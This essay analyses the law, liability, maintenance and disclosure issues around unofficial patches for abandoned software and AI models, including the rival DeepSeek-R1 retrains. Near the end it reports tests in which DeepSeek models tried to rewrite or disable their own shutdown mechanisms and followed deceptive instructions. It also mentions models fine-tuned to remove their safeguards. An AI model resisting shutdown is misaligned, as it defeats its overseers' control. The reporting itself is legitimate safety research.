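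In April 2025, OpenAI undid a bad GPT-4o update for everyone, which it could do because it hosts the model. Outside patchers can't do that, so in this respect they should probably be more careful than a company with a hosted model.

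## Who may lawfully patch a program or a model, and who is liable?

No court seems to have ruled directly on whether someone may publish an unofficial patch, so patchers have to reason from cases about similar activities. Different rules cover studying a program, changing one's own copy, breaking a digital lock and giving the change to other people.

### Patching a program in the United States

Reverse engineering involves copying, which normally needs the copyright holder's permission. In the early 1990s the game company Accolade disassembled games for Sega's Genesis console to learn how to make its own games run on it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the parts of the program that copyright doesn't protect and had a legitimate reason for wanting them.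 That reason was compatibility. A patcher would be asking a court to extend the reasoning to fixing an abandoned program, which also sounds like a legitimate reason.

Section 117 of the Copyright Act allows "the owner of a copy" of a program to adapt it if the adaptation is an essential step in using the program on a machine (GovInfo, *Limitations on exclusive rights*). In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, read this broadly. A programmer had left a company and objected when it fixed bugs in the software he had written for it and added features. The court decided that the company owned its copies and could do both. In a passage quoted in Winget's *Digital Graveyards* (2026), the judges found it "anomalous" that someone who could keep a copy forever would not be allowed to fix it.

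In the Ninth Circuit, most people who pay for software don't own their copy. Under *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a customer is a licensee rather than an owner if the company calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfers and puts notable limits on use. Most commercial licences do all of this. The court soon applied the same test to *World of Warcraft* players in *MDY v. Blizzard*. Winget points out the absurd result that someone in Vermont might own a game disc while someone in California with an identical disc would not.

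Section 117 of the US Copyright Act is little help to anyone who wants to publish a patched program. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 17, §117*, an owner can pass on a modified copy only with the copyright holder's permission. The section's provision on "repair" covers repairing a machine, as FindLaw's *17 U.S.C. § 117* shows. It lets a technician switch on a broken computer without infringing the copyright in the software that loads.

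Patchers usually avoid this problem by distributing only the change. *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, a device that fitted between a game cartridge and a Nintendo console. It replaced individual bytes while the game ran, for instance to give the player extra lives, and left the cartridge unchanged. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not create a derivative work (a new work based on a protected one), because the altered game had no lasting form of its own. 0patch also changes programs in memory and leaves their files unchanged, so its patches look fairly safe under this decision.

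*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) reached the opposite result. Micro Star sold a CD of 300 levels that players had made for the shooter *Duke Nukem 3D*. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions for where to put it. The court still found that the files probably infringed, because they described the resulting scenes in detail and those scenes amounted to new stories about the game's hero. On this reasoning, correcting one byte in a weapon check probably doesn't infringe, but the quests and alternative ending that Werner Spahl restored in *Bloodlines* are riskier.

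Winget believes that fan-made patches for dead games probably infringe copyright, citing an article about game mods. He also cites a list by the campaign Stop Killing Games of 440 games that nobody can play and 196 that people can play only through unofficial patches. By that count, fans have made about 31% of these games playable again. The true share is probably lower, since forgotten games are the least likely to be listed. The list still shows that many people rely on patches of uncertain legality, and that copyright holders have mostly left them alone.

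An otherwise lawful repair can still violate Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks that control access to a protected work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and the current ones run until October 2027. One lets people bypass a game's online check after the company has closed the server, but only to play locally. Another covers repairs to consumer devices, which could help the owner of a talking robot. But these exemptions don't allow anyone to distribute tools for breaking the locks, so an owner may be allowed to make a repair but have no legal way to get the program it requires.

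In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for research into the safety and bias of AI models. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' main obstacles, such as account bans and rate limits, mostly weren't digital locks.

### Correcting errors under EU law

European law gives patchers a clearer right. SELOR, the Belgian government's recruitment office, used software from Top System in which one function didn't work properly. According to CMS's *Decompilation, defences and copyright*, SELOR admitted decompiling the program to disable that function. Top System sued, and in October 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works. The case concerned a 1991 directive, but SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021) notes that the current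 one has essentially the same provisions.

The right has limits:

- The buyer may decompile only as much as the correction requires, and may not use the result for anything else, as IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* explains.
- A contract can't ban error correction, but the law firm Wiggin notes that it can regulate how the buyer goes about it. It could, for example, leave corrections to the developer, though such a clause would make little sense once the developer had closed.
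- Copying the decompiled code still needs the copyright holder's permission.

The last limit makes it unclear how far the ruling protects someone who gives a patch to thousands of strangers. A patch that contains only the patcher's own code is the most likely to be protected, because each user who installs it is a lawful buyer correcting an error in their own copy.

In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the same court considered add-on software for a handheld PlayStation that changed values a game had stored in memory but left the game's code alone. The court found that this did not infringe the copyright in the program. 0patch replaces instructions in memory as well as values, so the ruling doesn't settle whether its patches are legal.

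### Campaigns for duties at the end of support

None of these rules requires a company to leave its customers with software they can repair. The Stop Killing Games campaign has tried to change that since Ubisoft shut down *The Crew*, an online racing game, in 2024. People who had bought the disc now get an error message when they insert it. The campaign asked for an EU law requiring publishers to leave future games playable, and collected over 1.29 million valid signatures, according to the European Commission (2026).

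The Commission rejected the campaign's request on 16 June 2026. In its reply, *on the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026), it concluded that such a duty "would not be proportionate". It cited the publishers' intellectual property, the cost, and the security risks to players once a company stops supporting a game. The Commission acknowledged that few publishers keep their games playable and that communities more often do so, by reverse-engineering games or running their own servers. But it offered those communities no new rights, and plans instead to explore a voluntary code of conduct with the industry.

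The Commission also points out in its reply that customers may already be entitled to a partial refund. If someone pays in advance for five years and the company ends the service after four, it owes them a refund for the fifth. Without a fixed period, the amount depends on how long the customer could reasonably have expected the service to last. These rules cover digital services generally, so they should also apply to a paid chatbot. A refund would help a customer replace a discontinued model but wouldn't help anyone repair it.

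The campaign then turned to the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, as Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reported. The Commission proposed the act on 11 November 2026. Game preservation is not among its main measures, according to GameTechReport's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026), so the campaign plans to ask members of the European Parliament to add rules for online games.

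A California bill, AB 1921, came closer to success. It would have required game companies to give 60 days' notice before ending the services a game needs, and then to provide a playable version, a patch or a full refund (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1921*, 2026). The state Assembly passed it by 43 votes to 16. On 29 June 2026 it failed in an eleven-member Senate committee because only four members voted for it, while three voted against and four did not vote. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) mistakenly reports that the committee passed the bill.

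The committee agreed that it could reconsider the bill, but LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) lists no further action. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) confirms that the two-year session has ended, so the bill is dead. A volunteer said the campaign would return with paid lobbying and bills in other states, according to Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*.

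The law firm FKKS argued that the bill would have forced companies to release private server software or rebuild their games at great expense, and that companies might no longer have the rights to licensed music or actors' likenesses. Developers of hosted AI models would raise similar objections to such a law, since the equivalent of a playable game would be the model's weights. They would also have a stronger safety argument, because anyone with the weights could cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

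From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to fix security flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, which normally means at least five years. They must also tell buyers the month and year in which support will end. A non-binding recital encourages companies to consider releasing their source code after that, either to the public or to another company willing to keep fixing flaws, but the act doesn't require it. The act's duties concern security, so they don't cover a chatbot's dangerous medical advice.

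### Do the software rules fit weights?

US law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result. A model's weights look more like data that a program reads. Copyright in the weights is also doubtful, because US copyright protects only human authorship and an algorithm set the numbers. Courts have not settled either question.

If weights aren't a program, the right to correct errors under *Top System* doesn't cover them. This would matter for a model locked inside a device, but it hardly matters for an open-weight model, because the patcher has nothing to decompile and the developer's licence usually allows changes. Even if the right did apply, the owner would have to show that a dangerous answer was an "error". The court had in mind defects that stop a program from working as intended, and a developer could reply that a model trained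 to answer every question is working as intended when it gives a dangerous answer.

The owners of works used in training may also have rights in the weights. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, London's High Court had ruled that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures. Higher courts may rule differently, but until they decide, publishing a whole retrained model is riskier than publishing a small adapter.

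For now, the developer's licence is the best guide to what a patcher may do. These are the main terms for three well-known open-weight releases:

| | DeepSeek-R1 (MIT licence) | gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | Llama 4 (Meta's own licence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a modified version | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but not for people or companies based in the EU |
| What to include | The copyright notice and licence | The licence, existing notices and a note in each changed file | The licence, a notice and the words "Built with Llama" |
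| Name of the modified model | No rule | No right to use OpenAI's trademarks | Must begin with "Llama" |
| Limits on use | None | None in the licence | Meta's use policy, and a separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users |

The restriction on Llama 4 applies to models that handle images as well as text, which all the released versions do. Meta therefore permits a volunteer in Boston to patch one, but not a volunteer in Berlin. Older text-only versions, such as Llama 3.1, don't have this restriction. Patchers also need to check what a model was built from. Some of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 began as Llama models, so Meta's terms still apply to them.

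These terms can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Under *MDY v. Blizzard*, breaking a licence term is copyright infringement only if the term protects a right that copyright grants, such as the right to make copies. Otherwise it is just a breach of contract. If nobody owns copyright in weights, a developer may have only a contract, which might not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

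Patchers who copy the behaviour of a reference model also have to check that model's terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. It is unclear whether a safety patch for someone else's abandoned model would count as competing. A careful patcher might prefer DeepSeek's R1, because DeepSeek explicitly allows people to train other models on R1's answers.

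### When does a patcher become a provider?

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" of a model or system, who is normally the developer. A patcher can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

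Almost no safety patch will reach that limit. The computing power needed for training is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. N stays the same when someone fine-tunes a model, so only the tokens matter. For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a third of the 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens is about 2 trillion. A patch made from 15,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use 15 million tokens, about 130,000 times less. Even all the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family would amount to only about 2% of the limit.

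If the patcher can't find out or estimate how much computing power the developer used, the guidelines substitute a fixed limit. For most models it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The example patch would need around 6 × 10¹⁷. A patcher who crossed the limit would have to document only their own changes.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system, such as software that selects job applicants, becomes its provider, regardless of how much computing power the change takes. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A tiny adapter could qualify, even if it makes the system safer overall. But publishing an adapter doesn't modify anyone's system, so the provider's duties would normally fall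 on the company that installs it. A company can also become a provider by putting a general chatbot to a high-risk use.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026.

### Who pays when a patch causes harm?

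The EU's Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A company can't avoid this liability by supplying its product "as is", the terms on which Embodied supplied OpenMoxie.

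Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. They can avoid that liability by proving that the defect was in a part their change didn't affect. This may be easy to prove for a one-byte patch but harder for an adapter, which can affect every answer a model gives.

If safety laws don't define a "substantial" change for that kind of product, a modification counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee and also creates a new danger or increases an existing one. A patch that only made a model safer wouldn't meet this definition. But without wide testing, a patcher can't be sure that the patch did only that, since fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

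Volunteers get an exemption, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A paid service like 0patch would not be exempt, and a company that builds exempt software into a product is liable for defects in that software. It is uncertain whether an adapter qualifies, because the lawmakers had in mind software with openly shared source code, and an adapter has no source code. The closest equivalent is probably the training examples, so a volunteer who publishes those under a free licence has a better case for exemption.

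The original developer can still be liable for a defect caused by a lack of safety updates, if providing them was within its control. But the directive does not require developers to issue updates, and liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market.

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenager. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. A volunteer could also face an ordinary negligence claim, particularly if a careless patch made a danger worse.

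### An adapter fails in a clinic

Suppose a volunteer in Spain publishes a free adapter for an abandoned open-weight model, along with the training examples and test results. The adapter is meant to make the model refer questions about medicine doses to a pharmacist. In 2027 a software company builds the adapter into a chatbot, which it sells to a clinic. The chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of paracetamol, and the patient suffers liver damage.

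The patient's simplest claim is against the software company, because it made the finished product. That claim doesn't depend on whether the fault was in the model, the adapter or the company's own code. The company might show that the adapter had reduced dangerous answers from 12 to 3 in 1,000, but that would probably not help much. A court would judge whether the chatbot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a chatbot that recommends an overdose probably isn't.

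The volunteer is probably exempt from the directive but could still face a negligence claim under national law. That claim would be weak if the volunteer warned in the test results that nobody had tested the adapter in Catalan, and the company sold the chatbot to a clinic whose patients write in Catalan. It would be much stronger if the volunteer knew that the adapter failed on paracetamol and left this out of the results.

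An expert could test whether the adapter caused the injury by asking the model the patient's question 200 times with the adapter and 200 times without it. If the model recommended the overdose 150 times without the adapter and 10 times with it, the adapter probably didn't cause the injury. If the model never recommended the overdose without the adapter but did so 10 times with it, the adapter almost certainly made that answer more likely. The expert could run this test only if somebody had kept the model and adapter files and recorded the settings.

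The clinic might be liable for medical negligence if its staff should have been checking the answers. It would be in a worse position if its own technician had added the adapter to a finished chatbot without asking the company, because it would then take on a manufacturer's liability if the change was substantial. It could also become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, if the chatbot counts as high-risk and the duties for providers of such systems have started to apply.

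The patient would probably get nothing from the model's original developer. If the developer released the model before 9 December 2026, its liability falls under the previous directive, from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A developer that has closed also has no money to pay.

If the volunteer had sold the adapter to the company for €500, a court could treat the sale as a commercial activity and the volunteer as the manufacturer of a defective component. The patient could then claim the full compensation from either the volunteer or the company. A small business can partly protect itself by getting the company to agree in advance not to recover the compensation from it, but the patient could still sue the volunteer directly.

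## Who would maintain safety patches, and who would install them?

The software company in that example has a reason to install a safety patch, because it may be liable if its chatbot hurts someone. Most people who run an abandoned model on their own computer have no such reason, because a safety patch, unlike a game patch, mostly protects other people.

People who want harmful answers will leave the patch off. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that anyone with the weights can also switch off filters that a developer releases alongside a model, but it still considers such filters useful against accidents and against people who lack the skill to remove them.

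### Whom a patch can still protect

Some patches protect the person who installs them. A patch against prompt injection, for example, helps keep attackers away from the operator's files, so it is almost as attractive as a game fix. Other patches protect the operator's users. A school that runs an old model as a homework helper would want a patch that stops the model from describing methods of self-harm, even though no pupil would install one.

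A patch can also protect bystanders from accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a database that several companies share. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. For an agent, that is often the company that built the model into a product. The company could install a patch, but requiring a person to approve every deletion is probably more reliable and doesn't require changing the weights.

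How much harm a patch prevents depends on three things: the share of the harm that is accidental (a), the share of honest use where someone has installed the patch (i), and the share of accidental harm it prevents there (e). As a rough estimate,

reduction in harm = a × i × e

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 70%, i is 30% and e is 80%. The patch then prevents about 17% of the harm. Making it work perfectly would raise this to 21%, while getting twice as many people to install it would raise it to 34%. A patcher who has already fixed most of a fault may therefore do more good by finding users than by improving the patch.

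Finding developers to install safety patches could be difficult. Kim's study of retired models found that most developers changed their applications only after the old model had shut down, even though they knew the shutdown was coming. Developers may feel less pressure to fix a safety fault, because it has no deadline and the application seems to work normally.

The best hope is probably for distributors to install patches for people. GOG's customers get Spahl's patch along with *Bloodlines* and don't need to know it exists. A company that makes a program for running models at home could do the same with a safety patch. People could still remove it, but someone who only half-heartedly wanted harmful answers might not bother.

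### Two opposite repairs of DeepSeek-R1

Somebody has to decide what counts as a fix before anyone can install it. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, refuses many questions about Chinese politics. Within eight months, two outside teams had published retrained versions, one that refused fewer of these questions and one that refused more.

The American search company Perplexity saw the refusals as censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, it identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts, but did not disclose where the new answers came from. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". It tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, with people and AI judges marking how often it avoided answering. It also reported that the model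 matched the original in maths and reasoning. Neither test measured whether the new political answers were true.

*R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 1776 on 10,030 questions that the original R1 had censored, and R1 1776 refused none of them. The paper also got the original R1 to answer 600 of the questions and had two OpenAI models judge which answers were more accurate. One judge preferred the original's answer in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The two judges might make the same mistakes, but the result suggests that Perplexity's training replaced some refusals with made-up answers.

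Huawei and Zhejiang University published DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. Their project page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, using Chinese and English examples based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* reports Huawei's claim that the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harms. Huawei counted politically sensitive content among these harms, along with toxic speech and incitement to crime. The success rate fell to 40% when users disguised their requests, for instance as role-play. Huawei also reported that the model had lost less than 1% of the original's performance.

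A frank answer about Tiananmen would pass Perplexity's test and fail Huawei's. DeepSeek's intentions don't settle which test to use, since R1 probably refused such questions by design. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release.

People had a reason to install each version. R1 1776 answers more of its users' questions, and its page has shown 57,030 downloads in one month. R1-Safe could help a Chinese company satisfy its regulator. R1-Safe is more relevant to safety patches because it suggests that a legal duty can create demand for a patch the installer wouldn't otherwise want.

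A user in Berlin might want R1-Safe's resistance to incitement without its political refusals, but both are in the same weights. Spahl could split his software patch into two versions. Someone patching a model could try a separate adapter for each behavior, though the patches Arif and colleagues combined interfered with each other.

A guard model that follows written rules avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, applies whatever policy the operator gives it. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published a set of rules for it to use with teenagers. An operator who disagrees with a rule can rewrite it, and anyone can read what changed. But the larger version scored only 46.3% on OpenAI's own test with several policies, slightly above GPT-5's 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety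 Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Developers also don't have to act on the guard's verdicts. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves them to decide "how, if at all" to use those verdicts. And a guard can only block answers, so it couldn't have made the original R1 discuss Tiananmen.

Patchers can't avoid these disagreements completely, but they can publish the rule they followed, with examples of answers they counted as right and wrong. It would also make sense to start with faults that hardly anyone defends, such as recommending an overdose.

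### Who could keep a patch going

After a patch is released, someone has to respond when users find new faults. The developer could choose a successor to do this, as Epic did with OldUnreal. Anthropic made a similar handover with Petri, a set of tests in which one AI model puts another through simulated situations and a third scores the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, partly so that other companies would see the results as neutral. Petri works with any language model, so an outside maintainer could use it to test an abandoned one. This kind of handover is fairly easy while the developer still exists and can answer questions. The main cost is the successor's salaries, which continue long after the handover is announced.

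Escrow is a way to prepare for a developer's possible disappearance. The developer deposits material with an independent agent, who releases it if an event agreed in advance occurs, such as bankruptcy. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, similarly requires the companies that run endings such as .shop to deposit their registration data regularly, so that an emergency operator can take over if one fails.

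A deposit of model weights would be more dangerous to release. The agent could give a hosted model's weights to one approved maintainer instead of publishing them, but that maintainer would need money for servers and good protection against theft. The developer might also lack the right to deposit some of its training data. Someone also has to check every deposit by running the model from it, which is an expense for a disaster that may never happen.

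Customers sometimes pay to keep an old product. *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, describes "public extended access", which lets active users keep an old model for at least three more months at a price set by its developer. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from December 2025 as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice what Anthropic charged at launch. At that price, an application that read ten million tokens a day and wrote two million would cost $120 a day. The fee would buy more time with the same model and its faults. Barking Iguana also notes that AWS documents no such period for models launched since 7 September 2026.

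0patch sells repairs, and an outside maintainer could try to do the same for models. If a small team cost €100,000 a year and charged 0patch's €34.95 per computer, it would need about 2,900 paying computers, which a popular model might have. However, if a patch mostly protects other people, few users will want to pay for it.

That is the usual argument for public or charitable money. ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded in February 2025, has $27 million for shared safety tools, according to Maginative. In its first-year review, ROOST (2025) reported that it had accepted source code from companies and "revived orphaned but critical projects". It has since added safety models from Mistral and Roblox to its collection, according to its blog. ROOST is the closest existing body to a charity for abandoned safety software, but it works on tools such as filters, and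 maintaining patches for other companies' old models would be a new job. It could also find it awkward to publicise faults in its founders' products.

The cheapest arrangement is to put patches on a model hub such as Hugging Face and let volunteers maintain them. The hub page for R1 1776 lists 25 models derived from it, 12 of them compressed versions. A hub could use such a list to warn the owners of derived models about a fault, though it couldn't make them respond. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, so nobody could review all their patches by hand. A patch may also be on several hubs. TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* names five platforms that carry R1-Safe, and its developers would have to correct a faulty release on every one.

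Each arrangement needs something different from the developer:

| Arrangement | What the developer must leave behind | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Weights, safety training data, private test sets, a list of known faults, and staff to answer questions | The successor, perhaps with a grant from the developer |
| Escrow | The same files, with instructions a stranger could follow and clear conditions for releasing them | The developer or its customers, in advance |
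| Paid support | Weights, tests and known faults, under a contract with the company doing the repairs | Customers |
| Public or charitable body | Weights, safety data and tests under a licence that lets the body share its work | Taxpayers or donors |
| Model hub | Weights with a hash for each version, a licence that allows changes, and a public list of faults | Volunteers and the hub |

Some of this material is risky to publish. Attackers could use a list of known faults, and patchers could train on public test questions without fixing the fault. A chosen maintainer can keep this material private, which is one advantage over a hub.

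The package should also include the developer's filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by the organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Someone who inherited only the weights would therefore have a model more than three times as likely to do this.

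A company that is running out of money probably won't prepare any of these things. Embodied managed to help Moxie's owners in its last weeks, but that was lucky. It would be better to prepare them before release, when the developer still has staff who know the model. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which it approves hosted and open-weight releases separately. Developers with a similar approval step could add a requirement to prepare the files for a future maintainer.

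### Telling somebody about a fault

Maintainers also have to hear about flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), by Longpre and Appel, proposes a standard report that states which system has the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policy it breaks and how often it appears. The paper asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules for testing. It also proposes a central body that would send each report to everyone affected, including model hubs and companies that build products on the model, and publish it after a delay.

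*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that they had little in common. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three let people report anonymously. Four of the 12 belong to AI developers and accept reports only about their own products, so they are useless once the developer has gone. The other eight accept reports about any system.

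FLARE-AI is the researchers' attempt to connect these systems. The reporter fills in one form with six required fields, and the program turns it into a file that other organisations' software can read. It then suggests recipients, which can include CERT, Carnegie Mellon University's long-established centre for handling software flaws. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched it in July 2026 and explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

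This system's definition of a flaw would be hard to apply to an abandoned model. The definition covers behaviour that violates an explicit or implicit policy, but it is unclear whose policy that is once the developer has gone. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a flaw "involves normative choices", and the two versions of R1 are a good example.

The other difficulty is deciding when to disclose a flaw. Buytaert describes how Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells every site owner to upgrade. If nobody is preparing a fix, secrecy only delays attackers until they find the flaw themselves. But publishing the flaw gives them a method that will keep working on every copy that nobody updates. A reasonable compromise would be to tell known maintainers, hubs and large operators first, then publish after a fixed period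 whether or not anyone has written a patch. Operators could then at least add a filter or stop using the model.

### Replacing the model instead

Often the best advice is to replace the old model with a newer one rather than patch it. The newer model usually costs the operator nothing to build, and its developer is still fixing it. Most of the replacements in Kim's study changed only the model's name. Developers can encourage operators to switch by stopping downloads of the old version and offering a safer one, which the UK AI Security Institute thinks can slow the spread of a harmful model and make it obsolete sooner.

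Patching may do harm if it leads people to keep a model they should give up, as Jesper Johansson warned about ZERT's patch for Windows 98. A more basic objection is that anyone attentive enough to install a patch could usually switch models instead. Suppose 1,000 operators run an abandoned model, 200 of them follow news about its faults, and 160 of those could easily move to a newer one. The patch is then the best option for only 40 operators.

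A newer model isn't always safe, though. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. A more capable model may also do more damage when something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to test a replacement with the same kinds of request it would use to test a patch, so replacing the model mainly saves the cost of writing the patch.

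The 40 operators in the example may have good reasons to keep their old models. One might sell a device with too little memory for any current model, so a small patch could be the only repair that doesn't require customers to buy new hardware. Another might have a fine-tuned system that took months to build. Kim found that replacing a fine-tuned model typically took hundreds of lines of new code, and the operator would also have to repeat the fine-tuning and find out what had changed. If the old system works well except for one dangerous fault, an adapter would probably be less work, at least until the next rebuild.

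Copies that nobody can withdraw are a harder case. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month. If OpenAI released a replacement or a patch, many people with copies would never hear about it. But many people use a model only through a program or service whose maintainer can patch or replace the model for all of them at once. Patching is easier than replacing when other parts of the product depend on the old model's exact behaviour.
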